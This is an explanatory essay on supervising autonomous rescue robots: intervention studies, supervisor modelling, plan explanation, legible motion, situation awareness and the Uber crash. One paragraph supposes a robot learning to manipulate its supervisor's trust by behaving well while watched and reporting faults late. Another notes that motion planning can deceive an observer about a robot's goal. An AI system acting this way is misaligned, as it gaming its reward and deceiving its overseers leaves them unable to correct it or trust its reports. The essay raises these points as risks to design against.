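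However, the operators said this in interviews, and nobody measured whether they intervened less afterwards. If they did, the last supervised missions would have been more like the unsupervised ones, and one operator was trying to be "hands-off" by mission 11. This could be one reason why the gap almost disappeared on the third day, though the course may simply have been easier. The operators still found some of the robots' behaviour hard to understand, even after missions that had gone well.

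### When intervention did harm

The clearest example comes from Navinda Kottege, who led CSIRO's team, in Kleiner's *Why The Future Of Disaster Relief Will Rely On Robots*. A robot would not enter a corridor that had unexplored ground beyond it, so the operator took over and steered it in. The robot's software had detected that the corridor's slope was too steep for it, but the operator had missed this. The robot flipped over backwards and crushed the drone it was carrying.

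One of the operators in the experiment described a similar event in a cave, possibly the same one. The operators lacked confidence in the autonomy and took control, causing robots to roll over and damaging the hardware. The CSIRO team responded with directed autonomy's priority areas, which let the robots choose their own route.

Robinson and colleagues also repeat an estimate from Robin Murphy's work that operators contribute to more than half of robot failures. This estimate can't show whether operators do more harm than good. An operator who drives a robot over difficult ground will be involved in most of its failures, and the estimate leaves out the failures that operators prevent.

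### Does it take an expert?

Both operators in the field experiment were experts. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 people with different amounts of experience. The study's simulator used CSIRO's own software and maps based on real tunnels. Each person watched recordings of a robot exploring four tunnels and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from that point to see how much more ground the robot covered.

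The robot performed better when supervised by the five experts and eleven intermediates than when working alone. With the eleven novices, its performance didn't differ significantly from working alone, and some of their interventions made things worse. The novices tended to intervene early, while the experts gave the robot time to resolve problems itself. Yet the novices who rated their confidence averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8 and well above the intermediates' 4.2.

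In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble there until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed that mistake.

These results probably overstate the benefit of intervention, because Jiang and colleagues built a failure into every scenario, so there was always something to fix. They also analyzed each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people, and they seem to have used a single autonomous run per tunnel, so the differences are less certain than the significance tests indicate. But the pattern for novices is plausible, and it matters for rescue services, whose staff may use a robot only a few times a year.

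No later field study seems to repeat the comparison with an unsupervised condition, but newer field tests can still show how supervisors spend their time. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes one operator working with five robots in a Swiss quarry on a simulated lunar prospecting mission. The robots worked autonomously 86% of the time by the researchers' measure, yet the operator was busy for 78% of the mission. The operator spent about 31% of the mission on teleoperation, 27% on monitoring and almost 20% on troubleshooting. The workload was this high partly because water had disabled the scout robot, so the operator had to mark targets by hand.

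### When supervision paid

Supervision was most clearly useful when a robot had stopped making progress and needed only a little help. This happened in mission 6 and in the quarry test, where a software and network fault kept one robot from running its autonomous program. The operator instead drove it around as a mobile camera and used its pictures to help guide another robot. *SAFARI* (2026) reports a similar problem in field missions with a robot that explores and inspects outdoor sites. Fast camera movements disrupted the robot's estimate of its own position, false obstacles appeared around it on the map, and it could no longer compute a path until someone intervened.

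Supervision also helped when time was short. In missions 1 and 2, both teams ended with 15 objects, but the supervised team detected its fifteenth almost nine minutes sooner according to the mission tables, or eleven and a half minutes sooner according to the study's text. An operator who can see which part of the map is still missing may be especially useful late in a search. In *SAFARI*, covering the last tenth of the area generally took at least as long as covering the first nine tenths, and on one mission people stepped in to speed up the last region because the robot was overheating and its battery was low.

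Supervision added little or nothing on a course that suited the robots. In missions 11 and 12, the supervised and unsupervised teams both found all 16 objects, and the unsupervised team finished almost four minutes sooner. If the tunnel robots are moving steadily through open passages, their supervisor can probably help more by opening the survivor pictures than by improving the robots' routes.

A supervisor should be most careful when a robot won't go somewhere. It may be stuck because of a false obstacle, in which case steering it manually will help, or it may have detected a slope that she can't see on her screen. The two cases look alike from the base station, so she needs to find out why the robot stopped before she takes the joystick.

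## How a robot models its supervisor and makes itself understood

When a tunnel robot stops at a slope that the supervisor can't see on her screen, a short message giving the reason could keep her from driving it onto the slope. Most of the other facts the robot could send would waste her time. To choose the useful one, its software has to estimate what she already knows, what she is trying to do and what she expects from the robot. It has to infer these from things it can record, such as her commands and how long she takes to answer, and each estimate can go wrong in a different way.

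| What the software estimates | What it can measure | How the estimate can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Commands, steering movements, gaze | The same movement fits several goals |
| Knowledge | Which messages and map updates she received and opened | She opened a message without taking it in, or learned something by telephone |
| Skill | When, how often and how well she intervenes | A hard situation makes a good operator look clumsy |
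| Workload | Response times, unopened messages, pulse, pupil size | Heat, light or fear affects the body much as effort does |
| Trust | How often she cancels the robot's plans | She cancels a plan because she has better information |

### Goals

Robots commonly estimate a supervisor's goal with Bayes' rule. The software lists the goals she might have. For each one, it multiplies the probability, before she acted, that she had this goal by the probability that someone with this goal would act as she did. The goal with the largest product is the best guess. If she uses the joystick to steer a robot round the right side of a rubble heap, that suggests she wants the right-hand branch of the tunnel. But if the left side is impassable, she would have steered right whichever branch she wanted, so the movement is not evidence of her goal.

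Such software can only choose among the goals on its list. Recent systems use vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text. *Casper* (2025) describes a system that runs in the background while a person drives the robot. It predicts which skill the person wants, such as "navigate", and which object the skill applies to, such as the door. It then carries out the task using a library of skills.

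In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) dropped the fixed list and trained a model called VIM on recordings of robot arms to describe in words both the current action and the mission it serves. It describes both because picking up an apple doesn't reveal whether the apple should go on a plate or into a basket. VIM receives pictures from four moments and a list of the actions completed so far. The researchers scored each description by how close its meaning was to the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. VIM's mission descriptions averaged 0.82, compared with 0.55 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. VIM scored 0.72 on examples whose action and mission were both absent from its training data.

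VIM was also tested on a real arm. An operator began a task by hand, VIM proposed the mission, and once the operator approved it, a second program took over. Operators spent about 40% less time steering than when GPT-5.6 Luna made the guesses, though there were only five trials on each of five tasks. The second program moved the arm more slowly than a skilled operator would, so the whole task wasn't always quicker. VIM also lacks a reliable measure of its own confidence, which makes the operator's approval an important safeguard. The similarity score could also mislead a rescue team, because two descriptions that differ only in "left" and "right" can count as close in meaning even though they would send the robot down different branches of a tunnel.

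### Skill

Software that can estimate a supervisor's skill could give beginners more guidance and interrupt experts less. Jiang and colleagues ran a simulator study of 27 people to look for behaviour that might reveal this skill. Each tunnel had a built-in failure, and they timed interventions from the point when the robot had been stuck there for ten seconds. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall, while one expert reported intervening because the route was inefficient.

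The groups also differed in how they placed the waypoint. Most people put it close to the robot, but the experts turned the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often had the robot facing the wrong way, which led to detours. In one tunnel they sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

These are differences between groups, but a robot has to judge an individual supervisor. The statistics that Jiang and colleagues report imply that expertise accounted for about 7% of the variation in timing, while the choice of tunnel accounted for about 30%. An early intervention is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor is a novice, because the robot may just have run into trouble early.

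The study's design raises other doubts. The researchers grouped people afterwards by self-reported experience. The experts had used the simulator for one to five years, so part of their advantage may be familiarity with it. The recording ended as soon as a person placed a waypoint, so nobody could correct a bad one or learn from the result. The finding that novices were as confident as experts is based on 19 people, because the other eight gave incomplete answers.

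Jiang and colleagues also review earlier attempts to estimate skill automatically. One system grouped operators by how long they took and how often they sent commands, then helped them where they were weak, but it did not account for people improving with practice. Another counted how many rounds of feedback a person needed to teach a robot a task, so someone who accepted poor work early could be rated an expert.

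### Workload and trust

Workload changes during a mission, so the software would have to keep updating its estimate. The project page *Human-Robot Teamwork during Disaster Response* notes that growing fatigue or stress can impair an expert's performance, and lists a simulated rescue task that the project developed to measure people's mental states. Response time is the easiest sign to record, and it rose in the CSIRO field missions when operators were also directing robots. But an operator may reply slowly only because the picture was hard to judge, or quickly because she is so overloaded that she has started approving pictures without looking properly.

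Body sensors can monitor the supervisor without requiring her to answer messages, but their signals are noisy. Her pulse rises if she has just carried a robot from the van, and her pupils widen with mental effort but shrink when the sun comes out. The software can correct for some of this by comparing the readings with her own resting values. The readings may also reveal health information that her employer doesn't need. If a wristband recorded that she was exhausted before a fatal mistake, investigators would want the recording, and a supervisor who expects this may prefer not to wear one. The software could delete the readings after each mission, but then nobody could check whether its estimates had been right.

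Trust is even harder to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supervisors who trust a robot cancel one in ten of its routes, while those who distrust it cancel six in ten. The software starts with an 80% probability that the supervisor trusts the robot. When she cancels a route, it compares 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for trust with 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for distrust, so the probability of trust drops to 0.08 out of 0.20, or 40%. A second cancellation lowers it to 10%. Yet she may have cancelled both routes because the police had told her where to find the minibus. The software cannot consider this explanation because its designers did not include the possibility that she knows more than the robot does.

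A robot that models its supervisor's trust could also learn to manipulate it. If engineers reward the software for missions with few interventions, it may learn to take easy routes while the supervisor is watching, or to report faults late, because she then steps in less. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a learning program keeps whatever behavior raises its score. Engineers can lower the risk by rewarding the software for finding survivors rather than for avoiding interventions, and by barring it from delaying or withholding fault reports. Some risk would remain, because if most of her interventions waste time, discouraging all of them, including the few that would have saved someone, could still improve the average score.

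### A detour that looks like a fault

Many misunderstandings arise simply because the supervisor lacks information the robot has, not because of distrust. Suppose a tunnel robot has orders to photograph the minibus. The supervisor's map, which predates the collapse, shows a 40-metre passage as the shortest route and a 90-metre detour. The robot's lidar has detected that rubble fills the passage and that a fallen wall has opened a new 60-metre route, but the radio fails before either update reaches her. When the link returns, she sees the robot driving away from the minibus, takes this for a fault and orders it back. It drives to the rubble, plans again and sets off for the gap in the wall a second time. This looks even more like a fault, so she reaches for the joystick.

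A robot's plan can look wrong to its supervisor even when both have reasoned correctly, because they are working from different maps. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as a way to repair such differences. The robot's model contains its map, its goal, what each action requires, and how much each action counts against a plan. The robot also keeps a second model, which contains the supervisor's version of the same information. Its plan is the best one in the first model but not in the second. An explanation is a set of corrections to the supervisor's version that makes the robot's plan more sensible there. A complete explanation makes it the best plan available, and the shortest complete explanation does so with the fewest corrections.

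Suppose the two maps differ in ten places. The software starts from the supervisor's map and tries corrections from the robot's map, recalculating the best route each time. If it corrects only the passage, her best route becomes the 90-metre detour, because the gap isn't on her map. If it adds only the gap, the 40-metre passage still looks shortest. With both corrections, the 60-metre route is best, and the search ends. The robot sends her only those two corrections.

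Sending all ten would also work, but it would use more of the radio link and more of her attention. If the robot sent only the facts about its own route, she would hear about the gap but not about the rubble, which is in a passage the robot never enters, and she would still wonder why it didn't take the short way. The smallest sufficient explanation can also stop working if she later hears about a second gap but not that it is flooded, because the robot's route then looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer type of explanation that stays valid whichever of the remaining differences she learns about.

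The robot and the person can also differ in what they know about the robot's body, not just in their maps. In the paper's example, a Fetch robot (a wheeled machine with one arm) has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this may think the movement is pointless. To explain it, the robot only needs to tell them that driving requires a tucked arm.

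### What the method takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the software already has the supervisor's model, and that she can find the best plan in it as well as a computer could. In the tunnel, the software can record which map updates reached the base station, but that doesn't show whether she noticed them. If the record doesn't match what she knows, the robot may explain something she already knows and leave out something she doesn't.

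The search can also be slow, because each step requires solving a new planning problem. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, timed a version of it on two standard types of planning problem. It took 1 to 45 seconds when the models had two differences, and 53 seconds to 93 minutes when they had ten. Faster computers and approximate methods would help, but a collapse can easily change more than ten things. The search also doesn't always give a single answer. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be equally short, and that people value some of them more than others although the theory treats them as equivalent.

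Another method avoids guessing what the supervisor knows. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) starts from a question that names an alternative, rather than the "Why this plan?" that Sreedharan and colleagues start from. If the supervisor asks why the robot didn't take the short passage, the software adds that passage as a requirement and plans again. Here it would find that no such plan exists, and could tell her so. But she has to notice the detour first, and she needs time and a working radio to ask about it.

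### Do people find such explanations useful?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue task in a follow-up paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Twenty-two people played the robot and explained its routes to a teammate whose map was wrong. Most passed on every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most gave only the smallest set of differences needed to explain the route. So the mathematical definition is at least close to what people do when they have to be brief.

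Twenty-seven people played the supervisor. Each saw routes on twelve maps, could ask for corrections to the map, and earned points for judging whether a route was the best one or merely workable. Those who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly. After a complete explanation, they could do so just by agreeing with the robot, because the right answer was always "best". But people also did well on the maps where a partial explanation couldn't prove that the route was best (four or five of the twelve, as the paper gives both numbers), which suggests they were reasoning from the corrections.

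Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. However, the robot never proposed a route it couldn't drive, so the experiment can't show whether their trust would fall when it should. Participants also answered the question only once, at the end, so the experiment didn't test whether software can track a person's trust during a mission.

### Taking the route she expects

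The robot can also avoid some explaining by changing its plan. In *explicable planning*, the software looks for a plan that the robot can carry out and that is close to what the person expects, even if a more efficient plan exists. The tunnel robot can't use the 40-metre passage, but it could take the 90-metre detour already on the supervisor's map. It would then have to tell her only about the rubble.

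The software in Chakraborti and colleagues' work on balancing the two chooses the plan with the lowest value of

*number of facts to explain + α × extra cost of the plan*

where the designer sets α. The route through the gap needs two facts and no extra driving, so its score is 2. The detour needs one fact and 30 extra metres, so it scores 1 + 30α. The detour wins if α is less than 1/30, which means that the designer would rather have the robot drive 30 metres further than send one more fact. With a radio that barely works, that might be a good bargain. A robot with a nearly empty battery should take the gap and explain itself when it can.

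In a demonstration, a Fetch robot running the same software encountered a blocked corridor. With a low α, the robot cleared rubble from another corridor and had to explain one change to the map. With a higher α, it drove through an opening left by a fallen wall and had to explain three changes.

In the experiment with 27 supervisors, plans closer to what people expected had higher costs but needed less explanation. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one fact, while plans that fully matched the person's map cost 16 and needed none. Even with these matching plans, Chakraborti and colleagues found that people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. They attributed this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the difficulty of working out the best route by eye. The counts behind these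 figures are puzzling, because 27 people with twelve maps each make 324 cases, but the paper reports 447. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much keener on explanations than the other, so a single value of α is unlikely to suit every supervisor.

Software can learn what people expect. In *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), people mark each action in a plan as expected or not. The plan's score is the share of actions marked as expected, and a program learns to predict the scores of new plans. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) accounts for how expectations change while the robot is moving. Once the supervisor has watched a robot drive through the gap, she will probably think about the best route from where it is now, so carrying on towards the minibus will look sensible to her even if going through the gap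 did not.

### Legible and predictable motion

People also draw conclusions from the way a robot moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that these two properties can conflict. Motion is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the movement. It is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, usually a short, efficient path.

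Suppose two openings lie side by side twenty metres ahead, and a robot is heading for the right-hand one. A straight path is the most predictable, but for much of the way it looks almost the same as a path to the left-hand opening, so someone watching can't tell which one the robot will enter. If the robot swings out to the right at the start, its goal is clear within a few metres. But a supervisor who had ordered it into the right-hand opening would find the swing odd and might suspect a steering fault.

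The mathematics is Bayes' rule again, with the person now making the inference and the software predicting what she will conclude:

*P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)*

The software assumes that the observer expects efficient movement, so the probability it assigns to a path falls exponentially as the path becomes less efficient. Predictability then depends only on the efficiency of the whole path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual formula for legibility, which averages the probability the observer assigns to the robot's true goal over the movement, with extra weight on the early part.

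*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested this with 432 people recruited online. The videos showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. Participants averaged 6.75 on legible paths and 5.73 on direct paths; random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Other participants rated how well each path matched the one they had imagined, and direct paths scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale.

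The effects were small, and HERB was an exception because people didn't find its direct path more predictable. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, each described a different movement and gave a different reason. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. An engineer can therefore make a robot predictable only to a particular observer.

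Exaggeration also stops helping beyond a certain point. In a second experiment with 297 usable responses, moderately exaggerated paths were clearly more legible than the direct one, but stronger exaggeration brought no further gain. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw a moderately exaggerated one, and more inclined to believe the robot was heading for neither object.

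All of these people watched an arm or a dot at close range. The tunnel supervisor sees a symbol on a map, where a one-metre swing may be invisible or look like the robot avoiding a hole. Her screen can simply mark where the robot is going. Legible motion is probably more useful to a rescue crew standing near the robot without a screen. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers have hardly studied how legible motion affects the corrections people give to a robot they supervise.

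The same calculation can also find a path that makes the wrong goal seem likely. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) lists deception among the extensions of the method. A rescue robot has no reason to deceive its supervisor, so its designers can at least rule out any plan that would give the supervisor a false belief about where the robot is going.

Sometimes no movement will make the robot's goal clear, for example when the approach to the two openings is too narrow for a swing to either side. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot then explicitly give way or ask for clarification. The tunnel robot could stop short of both openings and ask the supervisor which one to take.

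## What the supervisor needs to see

A robot can explain a problem or ask about it only if its software has detected it. Otherwise, the supervisor has to notice the problem from what her screen shows. One such problem is drift, in which a robot's estimate of its position gradually becomes less accurate.

Suppose a tunnel robot drives 400 metres past smooth concrete walls. It tracks its position partly by comparing each lidar scan with earlier ones. Smooth walls look much the same from one metre to the next, so the software can underestimate how far the robot has moved, and these small errors add up. An error of 2% would put the robot 8 metres from where the map shows it, while its symbol still moves steadily along a tidy-looking tunnel. If the robot then finds a survivor, the position it reports will be off by more than the five metres that the DARPA final allowed.

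### From signal to consequence

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. *Establishing Human Situation Awareness Using a Multi-Modal Operator Control Unit*, by Larochelle, Kruijff and colleagues, calls them perception, comprehension and prediction, and the display has to support all three.

| Level | What she has to realise | What the display can show | How she can still miss it |
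|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The wheels and the lidar disagree about how far the robot has gone | A mark on the robot's symbol once the difference passes a set limit | The figure is in a diagnostics window behind the map |
| Comprehension | The position has been wrong since the smooth stretch began | A circle showing the possible error, and a different colour for the doubtful part of the route | She assumes the wheels slipped on wet ground |
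| Prediction | The survivor report is in the wrong place, and the shared map will mislead the other robots | A flag on every report sent since the drift began | She corrects the robot's position but leaves the old report as it was |

A display can easily stop at the first level, showing a scan-matching score that only the engineer who programmed it understands. The rescue crew depends on the third level, because they need to know which report to stop trusting and don't need to know that a robot is lost.

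The circle can also mislead, because the same software computes both the position and its likely error. If it matches a scan to the wrong stretch of wall with high confidence, the circle stays small. The supervisor therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the position estimate. For example, if the camera picture shows emergency door 14 beside the robot and the map puts that door 8 metres further on, she can detect the drift even though the software hasn't.

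### Why watching isn't enough

She will only make that comparison if she is looking, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective visual attention applies here, but even a supervisor who keeps her eyes on the screen can lose track. She sees whether each command has the effect she expected when she drives a robot herself, but she makes no such predictions when it drives itself, so nothing surprises her. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Rescuing Interfaces*, Yanco and Drury mention that people in their earlier usability studies lost situation awareness after long periods of autonomy. They suggest this may be one reason most teams at the rescue-robot competitions they studied preferred to drive by hand.

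*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), which used a mock disaster mission, notes that operators who have to shift attention between robots and other tasks struggle to build up situational awareness quickly. The tunnel supervisor makes this shift every time she returns to a robot after answering the radio.

People also learn not to check reliable automation. If the supervisor compares a robot's position with its camera picture fifty times and they agree every time, the fifty-first comparison seems like a waste of a minute, and it usually is. This is overtrust, and it can develop in a sensible person because she sees no harm from the checks she skips.

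### The Uber crash

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

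| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her past movement at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
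| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds its first alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The operator had been streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, and nothing happened. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. One case can't show how much of her distraction the automation caused, since people also look at phones in ordinary cars.

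The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber's arrangements. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Uber's own software delayed braking because the company was concerned about false alarms, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene during the delay.

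An alert when the software first detected the object, 5.6 seconds before the crash, might just have been early enough. About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. But the software initially took the object for a vehicle outside the car's path, and a car that sounded an alarm for every such object would do so almost constantly. The repeated changes of label were a better sign of trouble, but after several of them too little time remained for a three-second response.

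No display could have solved this problem reliably, so some of Uber's changes after the crash let the car brake without waiting for the operator. The car's factory-fitted braking stayed on, and Uber's software could brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe. Uber also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. A rescue supervisor has more time to respond to drift, since it builds up over minutes.

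### Following a robot that has just failed

People can overtrust a robot even after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people through a building, half of them badly. A few minutes later, a fire alarm went off and artificial smoke filled the area. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 it had guided badly. In a small follow-up trial, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in.

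Some participants may have guessed that the emergency was part of the experiment, and people who expect to be safe are freer to act out of curiosity. The result is also the opposite of what happened in the CSIRO field missions, where expert operators distrusted robots that later did well on their own. Both groups misjudged the robot despite having watched it work, so experience with a robot is not enough by itself to calibrate trust. People also need to know which of its past successes and failures apply to the current situation.

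### Joining the map to the camera views

To check for drift, the supervisor needs to see the map and the camera picture together. Yanco and Drury compared interfaces at three annual competitions, from 2002 to 2004, in which operators searched a simulated disaster site for mannequins. In 2002, one team's operator drove for several minutes with the camera pointing to one side because the screen didn't show its angle. The next year, the team added indicators and put the video and map on one screen. Its average score, which Yanco and Drury calculated as mannequins found minus penalties for collisions and damage, rose from −1.8 to 2.2.

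Another team replaced an interface of 14 text windows with a single window in which video filled 47% of the screen. Over three years its average rose from 1.8 to 3.0, mostly because it received fewer penalties. Every team that came first or second used one monitor, except the 2002 winner. Yanco and Drury recommend a single monitor with a large video picture and no overlapping windows, because operators concentrate on the video and seldom check a second screen.

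This advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The teams also gained practice, the course and rules changed from year to year, and Yanco and Drury found no strong correlation between the size of the video window and performance. The improved single-window interface also meant that the operator could no longer see both robots at once.

The NIFTi project, a European effort to build rescue robots that work with people, combined a 3D map, video from two cameras and the robot's current plan in one display. Larochelle and colleagues report that three firefighters used it in a mock tunnel accident in January 2011. They had to find 15 items, including cars, danger signs and five dummies, and found 5, 8 and 11 items in runs of 10, 13 and 15 minutes.

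Each firefighter also sketched a map of the scene. Apart from one misplaced car, most objects were within about a metre of their true positions, so the firefighters had a good idea of what they had seen, but they were much less aware of what they had missed. None found more than two of the five dummies, partly because cameras 50 centimetres above the ground gave a poor view through car windows. Yet the firefighter who found two rated his performance 6 out of 7. A display could help by shading the spaces that the cameras have not viewed, because an empty area on a map otherwise looks the same whether the robot has searched it or only driven past.

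The trial tested only one interface, so it can't show how much the combined display contributed. An operator also needs time to use such a display. In the trial, driving and looking for routes took eight to ten minutes of each run, which left only two to five minutes for examining the scene.

If the mapping software stopped, the NIFTi display kept the last map on the screen. Larochelle and colleagues give this as an example of how parts of the system could keep working when others failed. An old map is better than none, but this feature would be risky for a drifting robot because a frozen map looks just like a current one unless the display also shows the map's age.

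### Filtering the messages

Three robots can easily send more warnings than one person can read. In Caltieri and Amigoni's *High-Level Commands in Human-Robot Interaction for Search and Rescue*, a simulator study from 2013, software ranks each incoming message by

*priority = (room on screen + reliability of the sender + importance) / 3*

Each component of a message's score runs from 0 to 100. The first is almost 100 when the message list is empty, about 40 when it holds five messages and close to 0 when it holds ten. The second starts at 50 for each part of the robot's software and changes as the operator marks that part's messages as good or bad. The third is 100 for a possible victim, 80 for a fault, 50 for a finished movement and 10 for anything else. Messages that score below 10 don't appear, and the rest disappear from the list after 25 seconds.

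Fourteen people tried three versions of the system in five-minute runs with two, five and eight robots. In the basic version, they used waypoints and teleoperation. The second version added commands such as "explore in this area", much like directed autonomy, and the third also added the filter. With five or eight robots, the new commands significantly increased the area explored but not the number of victims found. The robots sent more help requests and reports, which the operators had to handle. With the filter as well, people found significantly more victims than with the basic version.

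Caltieri and Amigoni think the filter made operators more aware of each robot's status, but they didn't measure that. The workload score also fell, but it counted commands, messages received and clicks, so hiding messages automatically lowered it, whether or not operators felt less busy.

The formula also makes the source of the benefit unclear. With these settings, a message about a finished movement always scores at least 16.7, and messages about faults and victims score more, so the filter can remove only "anything else" messages, and only after the operator has marked their sender as wrong at least six more times than right. Unless the testers changed the settings, much of the improvement may therefore have come from putting messages in a better order.

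The order of messages can also hide a warning. Suppose the tunnel robot's positioning software has raised six false alarms, which lowers its reliability to 18. With ten messages already on the screen, its next drift warning scores about 33. Software with a good record then sends a routine note that a robot has reached its waypoint, which scores 46 and appears above the warning. The warning disappears 25 seconds later. An engineer could avoid this by keeping fault messages on the screen until someone deals with them, and by combining repeated warnings into one.

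### Directing attention

Software can also guide where the supervisor looks. Jena, Reitmann and Topp (2025), in *Impact of Gaze-Based Interaction and Augmentation on Human-Robot Collaboration in Critical Tasks*, had 18 people search a simulated disaster site through six camera views. In one version, the system blurred every view except those with something to inspect. In the other, it blurred nothing and people steered the robot by turning their heads.

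| | Blurred views | Head steering |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped people found, out of 54 | 47 | 20 |
| Average time | 274 s | 679 s |
| NASA-TLX workload | 33 | 54 |

These differences are large, but the two versions differed in more than the blurring. Steering by head movement was slow and forced people to look where they wanted to drive rather than where victims might be. The study therefore doesn't show how much the blurring itself helped.

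The study also tested the blurring under favourable conditions. The trapped people were all in areas the system treated as worth inspecting, so participants never had to find someone in a view it had wrongly blurred. A real detector will miss some people, and blurring then makes the supervisor less likely to spot them. Participants seem to have sensed this. They asked for explanations of the system's choices and wanted to check them by looking at the other views. A coloured border around the urgent view would direct attention less forcefully but leave the other views usable.

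A robot's movements also attract attention, though not always when they should. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people without relevant experience as they watched recordings of two robots. Relative to the time the robots spent on each activity, people's eyes switched to a robot more often when it was handling objects and less often when it was driving or idle.

That is a problem in the tunnel, because a drifting robot is still driving and a stuck one may be idle. The finding is tentative, because participants couldn't intervene, and they had to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have changed where they looked. Participants also differed in which actions drew their gaze, though those who watched the same kind of scene agreed more.

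The Attune tool prompts operators to explain why they looked from one robot to another, then uses language models to summarise their habits. Designers could use this summary to make a robot less distracting for a particular supervisor, but Zhou and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this improves supervision. One participant couldn't tell whether the tool had helped them remember or had produced false memories, so the explanations may be unreliable.

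### Does more transparency help?

Transparency here means showing the robot's plan, its reasons and its uncertainty. If the supervisor knows the plan, she can notice when the robot departs from it. The reasons give her particular facts to check, and she can use the uncertainty to decide which robot to check first. In the Attune study, participants watched a robot more passively when they couldn't tell what it was trying to do.

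*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload, both when people supervised automated systems and when they responded to a system's proposals. The results varied with the task and with how well the designers had built the extra information into the main display. Because the experiments were so different, the review gives no single figure for how much a rescue supervisor would gain.

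Explanations can also persuade people when they shouldn't. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI system's advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The study did not involve supervising robots, but drift could easily produce the same effect there. If the map is wrong, the robot's software may report that it turned back because the passage ahead is a dead end. This explanation fits the map because both come from the same error, and a supervisor who reads it will probably trust the robot more than if she had seen no explanation.

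Transparency is most helpful for detecting errors when the supervisor can compare the software's reports with something the software didn't compute. A reason with a camera picture attached is easier to test than one given only in words. A circle showing the uncertainty in the robot's position is useful if engineers have checked it in trials, for instance by confirming that the true position falls inside the circle as often as the software predicts. Supervisors will soon ignore a circle that covers half the map all day.

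Extra information also takes the supervisor's attention away from what she should be watching. While the Uber car was moving, its tablet showed the route and the vehicle's progress. Engineers could have added the software's changing labels for the object ahead, but the operator would have had to take her eyes off the road to read them. A sound might have worked better. The tunnel supervisor has no road to watch, so her screen can show more, provided it doesn't cover the survivor pictures.

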